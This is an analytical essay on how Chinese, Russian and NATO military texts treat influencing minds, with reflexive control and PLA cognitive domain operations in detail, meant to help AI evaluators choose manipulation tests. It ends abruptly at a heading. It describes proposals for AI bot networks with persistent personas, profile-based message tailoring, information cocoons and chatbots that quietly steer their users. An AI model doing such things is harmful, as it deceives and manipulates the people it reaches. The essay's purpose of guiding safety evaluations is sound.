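# Chinese, Russian and NATO military thinking on influencing minds, and what it means for testing AI for manipulation

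## Military influence on the mind, and how to read what armies write about it

Armed forces try to influence how opponents, allies and civilians think, and their officers write a lot about how to do it. Chinese officers write about cognitive domain operations, which use information and technology to shape how an adversary thinks, decides and behaves. Russian theorists write about reflexive control, which means giving an opponent grounds for a decision so that the opponent freely chooses what the sender wants. NATO staffs write about cognitive warfare, which is military and non-military activity to gain, keep or protect an advantage in how people think and decide. Artificial intelligence appears in recent work from all three.

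AI developers and government institutes test AI models for manipulation, but they cannot run every test they can think of. What militaries publish about influencing people's thinking shows testers which abilities officers think are worth having. Testers need separate evidence to know whether anyone has bought those abilities, used them or got results.

### The vocabulary

Psychological operations, or PsyOps, are planned messages and other actions directed at chosen audiences, such as a leaflet urging soldiers to surrender. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Information Operations* (2023) gives their purpose as influencing perceptions, attitudes and behaviours to serve political and military objectives. NATO treats information operations as a staff function. Headquarters officers study the audiences, plan and assess activities that could affect people's will, understanding and capability, and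 coordinate those activities. For example, when a PsyOps unit prints a surrender leaflet, the information operations staff check that the spokesman's statements and the artillery's fire don't contradict it.

The observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, developed by US Air Force colonel John Boyd, is a model of decision-making in a contest. A commander observes the situation, orients (fits the new facts into existing beliefs and expectations), decides, acts, and then observes the result. An opponent can interfere with the loop by using false reports to corrupt observation, playing on old prejudices to distort orientation, or sending a flood of contradictory messages to delay the decision. In NATO's research report *Cognitive Warfare*, the alliance's chief scientist warns that adversaries already exploit vulnerabilities in the loop.

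Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, whether honestly or not. Manipulation is the narrower category of influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their emotional or cognitive weaknesses, rather than by giving them good reasons. A forged letter from a soldier's wife is manipulation, while a truthful leaflet about a garrison's hopeless position is only persuasion. Military terms do not follow this distinction. NATO requires its public affairs officers to provide "accurate and truthful information" and defines deception separately, but its definition of PsyOps includes nothing about truthfulness. An order for PsyOps software therefore does not show whether the buyer wants manipulation.

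Cognitive targeting means using data about individuals or groups to choose whom to influence, with what message and when. NATO's closest term is target audience analysis. This skill is distinct from writing well, because a model could write excellent appeals but be unable to choose whom to send them to.

Testers also distinguish between an AI's capability, propensity and efficacy. Suppose a company uses a chatbot to sell travel insurance. If a tester tells it to invent a deadline and it writes a believable one, it has the *capability*. If it invents a deadline in three chats out of a hundred without being told to, that rate is its *propensity*. If customers who saw the false deadline buy more often than customers who did not, the difference is its *efficacy*. NATO planners make a related distinction: measures of performance track whether their own side accomplished its task, such as delivering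 a million messages, and measures of effectiveness track whether anything changed as a result.

### Which texts carry authority

Military texts differ widely in how much they commit anyone to. Approved doctrine, the official guidance on how a force operates, ranks highest. It is also the best public evidence of present practice because, as the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy points out, it has to reflect existing capabilities and force structure. In NATO, the Military Committee assigns the work and the member nations must then approve the result, according to *AAP-47* (2019), the alliance's manual for developing doctrine. The nations approved *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022), the volume from which the rest of the series derives, and the information operations volume that followed a month later. Approval still leaves room for dissent. The United States entered a reservation against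 lexicon terms that had not gone through NATO's terminology process, and it directs its own personnel to national doctrine where that differs from NATO's.

Official concepts, which are an institution's proposals for the future, come next. NATO (2023) describes its Warfighting Capstone Concept, which looks some twenty years ahead, as an "aspirational North Star vision". Small Wars Journal reported the recent approval of the alliance's Cognitive Warfare Concept, which belongs in the same category.

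Military textbooks rank below concepts. Specialists most often cite *The Science of Military Strategy*, from the academies of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* classes it as teaching material, not doctrine as such, but says its writers had probably seen China's non-public military strategy. In War on the Rocks' *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* (2015), the China specialist Peter Mattis contrasts the textbook, which 35 researchers produced in coordination with the relevant PLA departments, with *Unrestricted Warfare*, in which two colonels gave their own thoughts on future war. He warns that analysts who prefer the colonels' book offer little insight into what the Chinese military has settled on. A decade later, Small Wars Journal's *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (2025) faults Taiwanese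 scholars for the same mistake, deriving Chinese cognitive warfare from "unrestricted warfare".

Essays in journals and newspapers rank lower still. Mattis (2015) writes in *Observations on PLA Studies* that most published views on tactics and techniques "are just opinions, not statements of PLA intentions". He cites a rule of thumb from the CNA Corporation, an American research centre, that an authoritative Chinese book is more likely to have principal editors and an editorial committee than an individual author.

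Outside analysts' summaries rank last among the sources, however good they are, because the analyst has already selected and translated the material. Careful analysts acknowledge this problem. For its study of Chinese psychological warfare, the American research organisation RAND (2023) drew on military books, journals, media reports and patent filings, and cautioned that none of them was "singularly authoritative".

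| Kind of text | China | Russia | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved doctrine | Joint operations guidelines exist; outsiders rely on what the PLA says about them | State-level doctrine and a short General Staff manual; little on how staffs run influence operations | Joint doctrine in an open series |
| Official concepts and strategies | Defence white papers; no published strategy for military AI | Foreign policy concepts, national AI strategy | Warfighting Capstone Concept, Cognitive Warfare Concept |
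| Textbooks | *The Science of Military Strategy* | Works by military scholars | Less important, since the doctrine is public |
| Essays | Very many, in journals and the *PLA Daily* | Very many, in military journals and newspapers | Research reports and officers' papers |
| Outside summaries | Many | Many | Some |

The table shows where the comparison is uneven. The British government posts NATO's joint doctrine publicly in a collection titled *Allied Joint Publications (AJPs)* (2013), which it still updates. It has withdrawn its copy of *Allied Joint Doctrine for Psychological Operations (AJP-3.10.1)* as out of date, so readers need to check the edition. For China, Finkelstein, in *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine*, had to work from what the PLA was saying about its new joint guidelines, and added what he called "informed speculation". For Russia, Reach and Atler (2022) reviewed *The Principles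 of Victory in Combat*, a 23-page manual by Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, and three colleagues, but most of the other Russian writing is debate.

Chinese and Russian debates also differ. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, compared a decade of Chinese and Russian writing on military AI. They found that the Party and PLA leadership define the main attributes of the current "form of warfare" in China, while Russian terminology is more diverse and contested. Chinese writers are therefore more likely to elaborate on an official position, while Russian writers are more likely to argue for their own.

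A fair comparison for a Chinese colonel's essay is NATO's own speculative writing, such as the chief scientist's report on cognitive warfare, which opens with a disclaimer that it does not represent NATO's official position. Comparing the essay with a NATO manual makes the Chinese look bold and NATO cautious, mostly because one is an essay and the other is a manual.

### Three ways to misread them

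**Military essays are not plans.** In 2013 Gerasimov published an article on the changing nature of war. Western commentators took it for the blueprint of Russia's operations in Ukraine and called it the "Gerasimov Doctrine". Mark Galeotti, who had coined the phrase, later apologised and wrote that no such doctrine exists. Fridman's *On the "Gerasimov Doctrine"* (2019) traces the article's ideas to two other officers. It suggests that Gerasimov wrote the article because Russia's politicians had begun to believe they could win conflicts without the military, and he wanted them to keep investing in it. Gerasimov's much-quoted 2019 speech devoted one short paragraph to the struggle over information.

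Chinese texts carry the same risk. PLA authors, Mattis notes, often fail to distinguish the capabilities they have from those they would like. Many officers who write for the public come from the political warfare and propaganda side of the house, and write to strengthen deterrence or improve the PLA's image, so that an essay about influence may itself be an attempt at it. The PLA has complaints too. Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, describes new regulations on military theory, in force since March 2026, and cites articles in the *PLA Daily* that criticise theorists for setting their own agendas and exaggerating their results. (The PLA has not released the regulations in full, so Tang, too, had to piece them together from official commentary.)

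The essays are still worth reading because they are decent evidence of what interests a military, though poor evidence that it has a programme. Fridman complains mainly that Western specialists missed more than ten years of Russian debate about combining military and non-military means, and were then astonished by Russia's actions in Crimea. Mattis likewise takes the existence of the Chinese debate as a sign of serious intent.

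**Translations blur terms.** RAND researcher Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) translates the Chinese term 认知域作战 as "cognitive domain operations", while Small Wars Journal translates 認知作戰 as "cognitive warfare". Both terms end in the same word, written 作战 in simplified script and 作戰 in traditional, but one translation has "operations" and the other "warfare". An English reader could easily think these are two ideas, or assume that the Chinese idea is the same as NATO's cognitive warfare. The word "doctrine" can mislead in a similar way. Russia's published Military Doctrine is a statement of state policy on war, not a guide for a headquarters. Western writers also apply their own labels to Russian thought, where the expression "cognitive warfare" is rare. Thomas (2019) deliberately left Western notions such as "hybrid" and "grey zone" war out of a long study of Russian military thinking, to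 avoid reading Western ideas into it.

**Each side presents its ideas as a response to its rivals.** Beauchamp-Mustafaga's *Cognitive Domain Operations* (2019), published in Taiwan as *共軍的認知領域作戰* (2020), traces the PLA's ideas mainly to the US military's emphasis on the cognitive domain and to Chinese leaders' belief that Washington had used social media to stir up revolts against authoritarian governments, as in the Arab Spring. *The Moscow School of Hard Knocks*, in War on the Rocks, reads Gerasimov's 2013 article as an account of how Russia's security establishment sees the threat from the West. NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future methods, introduced its Cognitive Warfare Concept in *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation* (2024) as a response to adversaries already waging cognitive warfare.

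Some of these claims are surely true. But an officer's account of the enemy's methods is weak evidence about the enemy, and it isn't an admission of the officer's own plans. It does show which techniques the officer believes work, which is useful for choosing what to test.

### From a text to a test

To get from a general's article to a reason for testing an AI model, an analyst needs to show that the article calls for a capability, that the military bought it and used it in the field, and that its use had a measured effect on people. The evidence can fail at any of these steps or at the final one, which is to test a model for the ability that produced the effect.

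People who try to infer what an army wants from what it publishes usually go wrong by misreading the text, as happened with Gerasimov. Budgets and habits also affect whether an army buys what it wants. Puranen and Kukkola describe Russian theorists who argued before 2022 that information superiority would decide future wars, and that manipulation and deception might even avert them. Meanwhile, the armed forces kept developing weapons for high-tech limited wars and nuclear deterrence. In China, the gap between theory and practice may be partly a delay. Tang expects that even after the PLA turns its new theory into doctrine, it may have to adjust its force structure and its use of equipment, and will then need several more months to a year of training.

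A procurement notice shows only that somebody had a budget. The contractor may deliver late or deliver something that operators dislike, or the buyer may end up using an influence system to monitor the news. A campaign that outsiders observe may also be the work of an intelligence service or a private firm with no connection to the officers who wrote the essays. A force can also buy and use a tool that none of its officers has discussed in public, so a lack of public writing is weak evidence of a lack of interest, especially where the doctrine is secret.

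A military can try to influence minds without succeeding. Small Wars Journal cites research by a centre that Taiwan's government set up to counter Beijing's narratives. The centre concluded that China had not been very effective despite continued pressure on the island. Effects are also hard to define. NATO's chief scientist describes cognitive warfare as distinctive partly because the attacker may act "without necessarily knowing the outcome of the behavioural change". If the attacker has no particular outcome in mind, an evaluator has nothing definite to measure.

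AI testers control only the link from effect to test, meaning whether a test measures what made a campaign work. If a campaign did shift opinion, the cause could be the wording of the posts, the choice of audience, the number of accounts or the timing. A test that scores a chatbot's arguments in a single conversation would capture only the wording. Testers also need to know the uplift, which is how much better an operator does with a given model than with the tools already available. If an older model that anyone can download writes posts that work as well, a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) has added little to the campaign, even if it scores high on the test.

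## Chinese texts: cognitive domain operations

### From the Three Warfares to the cognitive domain

In the early 2000s, the PLA began to group its influence work under the "Three Warfares". Psychological warfare targets an opponent's morale and will, public opinion warfare targets what audiences at home and abroad believe, and legal warfare tries to influence which side appears to have the law behind it. The PLA treated online influence work as a branch of public opinion warfare until the late 2010s. Since then, "cognitive domain operations" has increasingly become its main concept for online influence, according to Beauchamp-Mustafaga's testimony to a US congressional commission, *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024).

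The new name accompanies a new account of war. Chinese theory holds that every period has its "form of warfare", and the present form is "informatised" war, fought with sensors, networks and precision weapons joined into one system. An army wins by paralysing the other side's system, for instance by destroying command posts or disrupting the flow of information, and can use psychological means as well as missiles. The next form is "intelligentised" war, in which AI analyses the battlefield, proposes plans and runs many of the weapons. Puranen and Kukkola explain that a commander in informatised war needs to know more than the opponent, while in intelligentised war the commander must also act on that knowledge faster and disturb the thinking of the people on the other side. Cognitive domain operations appear to be the Three Warfares updated for intelligentised war.

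The idea of cognitive domain operations predates the term. The PLA was inspired by an American emphasis on the cognitive domain that goes back to a 2001 Pentagon report to Congress on networked warfare, which listed it alongside the physical and information domains. Chinese officers took up the idea quickly. *Characteristics of the Cognitive Domain Operations Envisaged by the PLA* (Naganuma, 2025), a Japanese defence ministry researcher's study drawing on the *PLA Daily* and other Chinese newspapers, cites an August 2003 essay that already divides cognitive superiority into superiority in perception, knowledge, psychology and decision.

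At that stage the concept concerned how commanders think in wartime. Beauchamp-Mustafaga describes a second phase, from 2013 to 2016, when PLA theorists worried that foreigners would use social media to turn the Chinese public against the Party. They soon saw that China could use the same methods against foreign publics, and by 2016 a leading military journal had extended the concept to enemy populations in peacetime. The concept therefore covered both commanders and whole societies before anyone applied language models to it.

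### How official is it?

China's defence white papers of 2015 and 2019 both describe a shift towards intelligentised war. Cognitive domain operations have much less official backing, and Naganuma found nothing about them in the 2019 white paper. The PLA's dictionary of military terms, published in 2011, defines none of the related vocabulary ("cognitive warfare", "cognitive deterrence", "command of cognition"), which became popular only later. Beauchamp-Mustafaga expects the next edition to include it. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* from the National Defence University lists space, networks, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology and intelligence as the new domains of war, but not cognition. Puranen and Kukkola, who collected Chinese material up to October 2024, still rely on that edition.

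There are some signs of interest higher up. In October 2022 Xi Jinping told the Party congress that the armed forces needed a larger share of "new-domain" combat capabilities, and a *PLA Daily* essay later said that these included cognitive ones. A year later the state broadcaster's Party committee resolved to get better at winning "cognitive warfare". Naganuma calls this a rare case of a Party or government body using the phrase in public. Neither amounts to doctrine, because the first is a newspaper's interpretation of Xi's words and the second comes from a broadcaster.

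Beauchamp-Mustafaga nonetheless thinks this is clearly the PLA's most prominent concept for influencing people online. *PLA Social Media Warfare and the Cognitive Domain* (Jamestown Foundation, 2023), however, calls the cognitive domain "nascent" and reports that PLA researchers more often treat social media as a channel for information operations than as a domain of war. The two judgements are compatible, since a concept can guide a specialist unit for years before the whole force adopts it. But because the concept is still at an early stage, nearly all the Chinese material on AI and influence consists of essays and journal articles, which rank near the bottom of the scale of authority.

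### What the word "cognitive" covers

PLA theorists who use the threefold division would place a radar station in the physical domain, the data it transmits in the information domain, and the commander's belief about what is approaching in the cognitive domain. One group of PLA researchers, many of them specialists in influence, argues that the cognitive domain is now the most important. They reason that a modern force tries to break the enemy's system without destroying the whole army, so the war ends when the enemy's leaders decide they have lost. Because that decision is psychological, they argue, influencing it directly would take fewer resources. *The Fight for Gray Matter in the Digital Gray Zone* (Cheatham, Geyer and colleagues, 2025) opens with a similar prediction by He Fuchu, a vice president of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, that "the human brain will become a new combat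 space". Other PLA writers divide the battlefield differently, and Naganuma found no agreed Chinese standard even for the word "domain" (域), which can mean a field of activity such as the economy as well as a dimension of war.

Zeng Huafeng of the National University of Defense Technology is one of the best-known theorists of the subject. In a 2017 essay, he and a co-author listed the contents of "cognitive space" as leadership, morale, cohesion, training and experience, situational awareness and public opinion. The Pentagon's 2005 description of the cognitive domain, which was about the minds of people fighting, includes all of these except public opinion, so the essay's list extends the idea from soldiers to whole societies.

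Zeng had already proposed four tactics for winning "mind superiority" in a *PLA Daily* interview in 2014:

- manipulating perception, through propaganda narratives;
- cutting off historical memory, so that people become open to new values;
- changing the paradigm of thinking, by converting elites to a different ideology;
- deconstructing symbols, to weaken national identity.

Most of these would take years, if not a generation. None depends on a single message persuading a particular person on one occasion, which is the kind of effect an experiment can measure. Zeng's later essay also drew on American psychological operations against the Soviet Union, so a Chinese account of why the Soviet Union fell considerably influenced his programme.

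A different scheme divides cognitive domain operations by what they do to the brain. "Reading the brain" means finding out how others think. "Controlling the brain" means influencing their thoughts and behaviour, or even directing them. "Resembling the brain" means designing computers on biological lines, and "strengthening the brain" means improving the mental performance of one's own side. Only reading and controlling have much to do with persuasion, and controlling includes methods that no chatbot could use. In 2018, researchers at Zeng's university listed light, electromagnetic waves and microwaves among the technologies for interfering with an enemy's cognition, alongside subliminal messages.

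The term "cognitive domain operations" still covers more than persuasion. In 2026 the Chinese defence journal *Command Control & Simulation* published a design for a system that monitors soldiers' physiological and cognitive states and adjusts the sounds they hear accordingly, presented as a contribution to cognitive domain operations. Some PLA writers are unconvinced by the neuroscience. Naganuma cites one who argued in the *PLA Daily* in 2021 that military uses of brain science would not arrive soon. Counting Chinese articles on "cognitive" operations would therefore overstate interest in AI persuasion.

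### What Chinese authors expect from generative AI

PLA writers seem to have paid little attention to ChatGPT until March 2023, four months after its release, but then they wrote a lot about it. Beauchamp-Mustafaga's survey of these texts found that most apply the technology to tactics the PLA already knew. They concentrate on producing text, but also on distributing it automatically and needing fewer people.

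Their main proposal is a large network of automated accounts. Earlier authors had wanted such accounts mostly for volume. In 2022 Long Yameng and Zhou Yang urged China to have "the courage to use social bots" and to drown an enemy's social network in an "information bombing". In April 2023 Zhou Zhongyuan and two co-authors described a more ambitious kind of bot. Zhou Zhongyuan is a leading researcher at an institute that supplies the PLA with command systems and belongs to the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group. He and his co-authors wrote that a bot built on ChatGPT could have a personality and a position, answer other people's posts and keep up conversations over a long period. They expected it to be harder to spot than human commenters paid to pose as ordinary citizens, and more influential. An information bombing only has to crowd out everything else people might read, and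 it hardly matters whether the posts convince anyone, whereas the ChatGPT bot has to stay believable and consistent for weeks to a person who can ask it questions.

"Precision cognitive attacks" depend on choosing the audience. Chen Changxiao and colleagues, writing in the magazine *Military Digest* in June 2023, imagined a model that analyses data about a person's preferences, builds a profile, and produces and delivers material to suit it. Other PLA writers also use the term "precision", which was popular before ChatGPT. Beauchamp-Mustafaga distinguishes between social media, which had already enabled Beijing to *target* a message at a chosen group, and generative AI, which might enable it to *tailor* the message to each group.

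Chen and colleagues also wanted to create or reinforce "information cocoons", groups of people who mostly encounter views they already hold, in order to weaken a society's mainstream values and divide it. They argued that the older method was expensive and easy to notice because an operator had to seize on a topic that was already trending. They expected a language model to sort people into small groups and give each group its own material, more cheaply and less visibly. Such an operation could succeed without changing anybody's opinion if it made people more certain of the opinions they already held.

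Finally, several authors expected chatbots to influence their own users. An assistant that millions of people consult every day might "subtly influence" them over time and change how they reason without their noticing. Almost all of this discussion is an accusation against Western models trained on Western text. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found no PLA writer who proposed that China build a slanted model and offer it to foreigners. Foreigners might end up using slanted Chinese models anyway, because Chinese rules require public models to censor political content, and a censored model will tend to give Party-approved answers wherever people use it.

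Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2025), two Chinese civilian scholars, take the argument a little further in a Chinese-language article on generative AI and international security. They repeat the familiar point that these tools produce material for cognitive warfare quickly and cheaply. They add that the material can now evolve faster than human writers could manage, and that it may pollute the information supply for a long time. They expect this to deepen divisions between states and raise the risk of conflict. This outlook is more pessimistic than most of what the officers wrote.

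All these texts are better evidence of what their authors hoped for or feared than of what the models could do. Most of the military ones date from ChatGPT's first year, and they credit it with abilities (profiling individuals, sorting crowds, delivering posts at the right moment) that require a whole system of data and software around the model.

### Li Bicheng's design

Li Bicheng, a computer scientist, had been working on that surrounding system for years. Li spent a career at PLA research institutions before moving to the civilian Huaqiao University, and continued to write with PLA researchers and receive PLA funding. By 2016 Li had begun designing a system for what Chinese authors call "online public opinion struggle", with functions for deceiving people online and guiding opinion.

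In 2019 Li and two co-authors, one of them from Base 311, the PLA's only known operational unit dedicated to influence operations, argued that the PLA's posts were mechanical and ignored differences of personality, occupation and age, so platforms easily identified and deleted them. The three wanted to replace hand-run false identities with "intelligent public opinion guidance", software that would write its own content, adapt it, and select the best time and method for coordinated posting. A 2020 article by Li, one of the same co-authors and two new ones added a simulation model of how such guidance might unfold.

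Li's papers are more useful than the later essays on ChatGPT because they start from a fault in existing operations. These operations struggled with individuality, the ability to sound like a particular person, and Li identified the problem before language models could solve it. Other PLA authors complained of related weaknesses. Engineers at Base 311 wrote in 2018 that the PLA had done little research on equipment for working on the major social platforms, and that it needed better language processing and analysis of users' feelings. A graduate student at a PLA political academy wrote in 2017 that readers spot mainland Chinese at once, and explained how posts should imitate Taiwanese vocabulary and sentence structure, which current language models do well.

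It is unclear whether anyone built Li's system. Beauchamp-Mustafaga treats the design as a sign that at least some in the PLA were ready to adopt generative AI, but found no direct evidence, as of February 2024, that the PLA was using it for influence operations. Chinese military procurement requests and leaks from contractors such as GoLaxy are separate evidence. Researchers have continued to publish openly. Li Ming (2025), in a Chinese journal article, used language-processing technology to build a simulation model meant to improve "cognitive confrontation capabilities". This Li works at the National University of Defense Technology's college of international studies.

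### Doubts at home, fear of the United States

Some PLA authors are cautious about generative AI. Hu Xiaofeng, a well-known PLA researcher, wrote in March 2023 that it "should neither be underestimated nor overestimated", and pointed to problems with training data, transparency and trustworthiness. A *PLA Daily* article that May noted that the models make things up and handle puns, cultural symbols and historical allusions poorly. Inventing facts may be only a modest defect in influence operations, but missing a joke could be worse because it reveals that the writer is foreign.

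Politics is another obstacle to adoption. Some Chinese experts asked ChatGPT where COVID-19 came from and got the answer "China". Even covert Chinese propaganda abroad apparently has to be acceptable to the Party, so an officer may be blamed for deploying a model whose output is not. Beauchamp-Mustafaga suggests the PLA might hold back for this reason, or spend time and money on politically reliable models that perform worse. This seems the most believable of the obstacles, because better technology does not remove it.

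Technical backwardness, by contrast, is largely no longer an excuse. In 2023 Zhou Zhongyuan and colleagues reported that Chinese experts estimated domestic companies were two to three years behind ChatGPT, with the defence industry well behind those companies. Wang Hsiu-wen's (王綉雯) *中共促進 AI 軍事應用之軍民融合策略初探*, a Taiwanese study of how China brings civilian AI into its military, finds that the gap with the United States narrowed quickly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. By that July Chinese firms had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges that the PLA "very likely rapidly adopted" DeepSeek's models in early 2025 and is likely using them for intelligence work, though this judgement rests partly on a contractor's claims about its own product. Such work may include studying the people the PLA hopes to persuade,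 but it is not itself persuasion. The PLA may never have needed the best models for persuasion, since Beauchamp-Mustafaga thought the original ChatGPT would be more than adequate for its basic needs.

Nearly all of this writing expresses fear of the United States. PLA researchers widely believe that the US government, and often the US military in particular, is developing AI to undermine Party rule or is already using it. In a July 2023 article, Zhang Guangsheng described an American "influence machine" that would combine generated content, personalised targeting and intensive distribution to subvert a country from within. Real American influence operations reported in the press reinforce this belief. Civilian writing is similar. In *Cognitive Warfare in Great Power Competition*, Wang Wen and Ding Zhuang (2026) describe cognitive warfare as an important instrument of Western strategy against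 China, then discuss building a Chinese system.

The fear appears sincere, but it also makes offensive proposals easier to publish. Long and Zhou presented their call for social bots as a reply to Western smears, and the US Department of Defense says Beijing regards its influence operations as defensive when they counter foreign subversion. The American system Zhang describes has much the same parts as Li Bicheng's Chinese one.

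### Leaders or the public?

Specialists disagree about the main targets of cognitive domain operations. Puranen and Kukkola write that these are the opponent's top-level decision-makers, although the concept also extends to influencing a whole population through culture and public opinion. Takagi (2026), in *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*, found that *PLA Daily* essays on military theory from 2023 and 2024 discussed cognitive domain operations mainly as mass persuasion. The more ambitious ideas, such as intimidating elites or directly manipulating senior decision-makers, "remain largely theoretical". Most of the essays' discussion of AI concerned battlefield awareness, support for commanders' decisions, and unmanned weapons, rather than mass persuasion or the manipulation of elites.

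Whether the target is a leader or the public affects what one would test. To manipulate a defence minister, a model needs detailed knowledge of one well-advised person and a plausible way to reach the minister. Mass persuasion requires a model that is cheap to run and writes fluently, but it can work even if most readers aren't persuaded.

Some of the disagreement comes from the sources. Puranen and Kukkola used books, academic articles and commentary from more than ten years, and coded them for broad assumptions about AI and war. That range helps show how a theory fits together, but it tends to favour the commander as target because the theory grew out of work on wartime command. Their remark about targets is also a minor part of a long article, and the passage cites only one Chinese text, from 2023. Takagi used just two years of one newspaper, but it is the PLA's official newspaper, and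 its writers were adjusting to ChatGPT in those years. This source may instead favour mass audiences as the target. If many officers who write for the public come from the propaganda side, as Mattis says, they will naturally think of mass audiences.

Naganuma's study also relies mainly on the *PLA Daily* but goes back to 2019, which makes it a useful check on Takagi's finding. The targets discussed in those essays include heads of state and officials, soldiers, social elites and the general public, and the aims include misleading an enemy's decisions as well as turning a population against its government. The newspaper does publish essays about manipulating leaders, so Takagi's finding is one of emphasis. Beauchamp-Mustafaga's survey of the generative AI texts supports that finding, with bot networks and chatbots much more prominent than anything aimed at a named official. The confirmation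 is only partial, because the survey draws on some of the same newspaper from the same period.

The two readings also answer somewhat different questions. Puranen and Kukkola describe whose mind matters most in the theory, while Takagi describes what writers discuss and how developed their ideas are. A PLA author could consistently hold that influencing a president's decision is the goal and that influencing the public is the way to do it. The texts on "public opinion decapitation" come close to this view. They describe destroying a leader's popular support, a tactic the PLA believes Washington used against Iraq and Libya. Zhang Guangsheng updates the idea with generative AI and the example of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela.

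Gershaneck (2026) argues in *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War* that the Party seeks "cognitive dominance", which the article equates with mind control, first to protect its own rule and then to expand its power. Takagi considers mind control a common misunderstanding of China's aims. They partly address different questions. Gershaneck infers an aim from the character of the regime, and a regime could have that aim while its officers write about drones and situation maps. Takagi's evidence is more helpful for choosing tests because it concerns what AI is supposed to do.

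More recent essays mostly fit Takagi's account. In June 2026 the *PLA Daily* published *Building an Intelligent Combat Ecosystem*, on connecting AI models across the services. Its examples include an army target-recognition model that air force jets could use, models for electronic warfare, and strikes planned by software and approved by a human. *Military Rules Come Before Algorithms*, published in the same newspaper in October, begins by noting that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war through technology alone. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), also identifies integration as the key to the PLA's goals for intelligentised war. A few essays cannot establish what the PLA as a whole thinks, but nothing in them suggests that better models have made persuasion its top priority.

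In a *PLA Daily* essay of 24 November on changing modes of cognition in intelligentised war, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026) discuss how China's own commanders perceive and decide, so a search for the word "cognition" can easily mislead. They want people to judge what kind of situation they face, machines to handle the quantitative work, and commanders to consult large models for comparisons with past wars and exercises. They expect commanders to stop looking for the single best plan and choose a good enough one from a set of probabilities. In their one example about the enemy's mind, they suggest that algorithms could extract the distinctive traits of an opponent's command style from large amounts of communications data.

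That would be a first step towards manipulating a commander, and some technical researchers are working on similar ideas. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in the journal that published the sound system paper, propose using large models that handle several kinds of data in a contest of deception over command information systems. The Chinese term they use (欺骗对抗) can cover both deceiving an enemy and resisting deception. Such a system would presumably mislead a headquarters with false but consistent reports, without needing to argue with anyone. Technical journals may therefore contain more about decision-makers than the newspaper does, which would help explain why Puranen and Kukkola's impression differs from Takagi's.

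An attacker who knows how an enemy commands still has to work out which false report would produce which decision. Naganuma finds little on that question in the Chinese literature, which has a long tradition of "attacking the heart", going back to ancient writers, but has not yet established a scientific theory comparable to Russia's reflexive control.

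## Russian texts: reflexive control, information confrontation and mental war

### Lefebvre's theory

The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Lefebvre developed reflexive control in the 1960s. He described it as a process in which one enemy "transmits the reasons or bases for making decisions" to another (translation quoted in Pynnöniemi, *Information-psychological warfare in Russian security strategy*). He kept publishing on the mathematics behind it for more than forty years. *The Inverse Task of the Reflexive Game Theory* (2010) lists his works, from a 1965 paper on the logic of reflexive games to a 2010 book of lectures.

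In reflexive control, the sender supplies premises and leaves the opponent to draw the conclusion. For example, the sender could use a few noisy trucks to make an enemy general's scouts report two fresh divisions across the river. The general, who would ignore a direct call to retreat, may then order one and later defend it as sound judgement.

"Reflexive" refers to the way each side's thinking reflects the other's. An attacker has a picture of the ground, of how the defender sees it, and perhaps of what the defender thinks the attacker is planning. The attacker can then work out which premise would change the defender's plan, and knowing what the defender suspects helps the attacker avoid an obvious trick. Pynnöniemi, following the American analyst Timothy Thomas, describes the target's concepts, knowledge and experience as a "filter" in which the sender looks for a weak link.

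The theory grew out of Soviet enthusiasm for cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in complex systems. Wilde and Sherman (2023), in *No Water's Edge*, quote Admiral Aksel Berg, who insisted in the early 1960s that no process was uncontrollable, though some were too complex for the methods then available. Lefebvre's later mathematics inspired similarly confident models. *Emotionally Colorful Reflexive Games* (2011) describes an imaginary director in conflict with three advisers. The director chooses which emotional influence to exert on each adviser. Under the model's equations, the decisions of two advisers depend entirely on the director, but this may not hold for real advisers.

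### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A defender has enough troops to guard the north or the south, but not both. If the attack comes on the guarded side, it fails and the defender loses nothing. If it comes on the unguarded side, the defender loses 10 points in the north or 6 in the south. The probability the defender assigns to an attack in the north is *p*.

The expected loss is 10*p* if the defender guards the south and 6(1 − *p*) if the defender guards the north. Guarding the north is better when 10*p* is greater than 6(1 − *p*), which means *p* is greater than 0.375.

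| Believed chance of a northern attack | Expected loss guarding the south | Expected loss guarding the north | Defender guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 4.2 | South |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 3.3 | North |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 5.7 | South |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 4.8 | South |

Suppose an attacker plans to strike in the south and uses dummy vehicles and fake radio traffic to suggest an attack in the north. If these signals raise the defender's estimated probability of a northern attack from 0.30 to 0.45, the defender moves troops north and leaves the south open. If the defender starts at 0.05, the same increase of 0.15 brings the estimate to only 0.20, and the troops stay where they are.

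Average belief change is therefore a poor measure of reflexive control, and researchers have to look at what people decide. A researcher who questioned both defenders before and after the deceptions would record a 15-point change in each and rate the two deceptions as equally successful. Yet a three-point rise, from 0.36 to 0.39, would have affected the decision more than the second deception did.

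The attacker also has to know how much the defender fears losing each area. If the defender privately rated the loss of the south at 10 and the north at 6, the threshold for guarding the north would be 0.625, and signals that raised the defender's belief in a northern attack to 0.45 would fail. A defender who realizes the vehicles are dummies also learns that the attacker wants the north guarded, which is good evidence of an attack in the south.

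### Information packets

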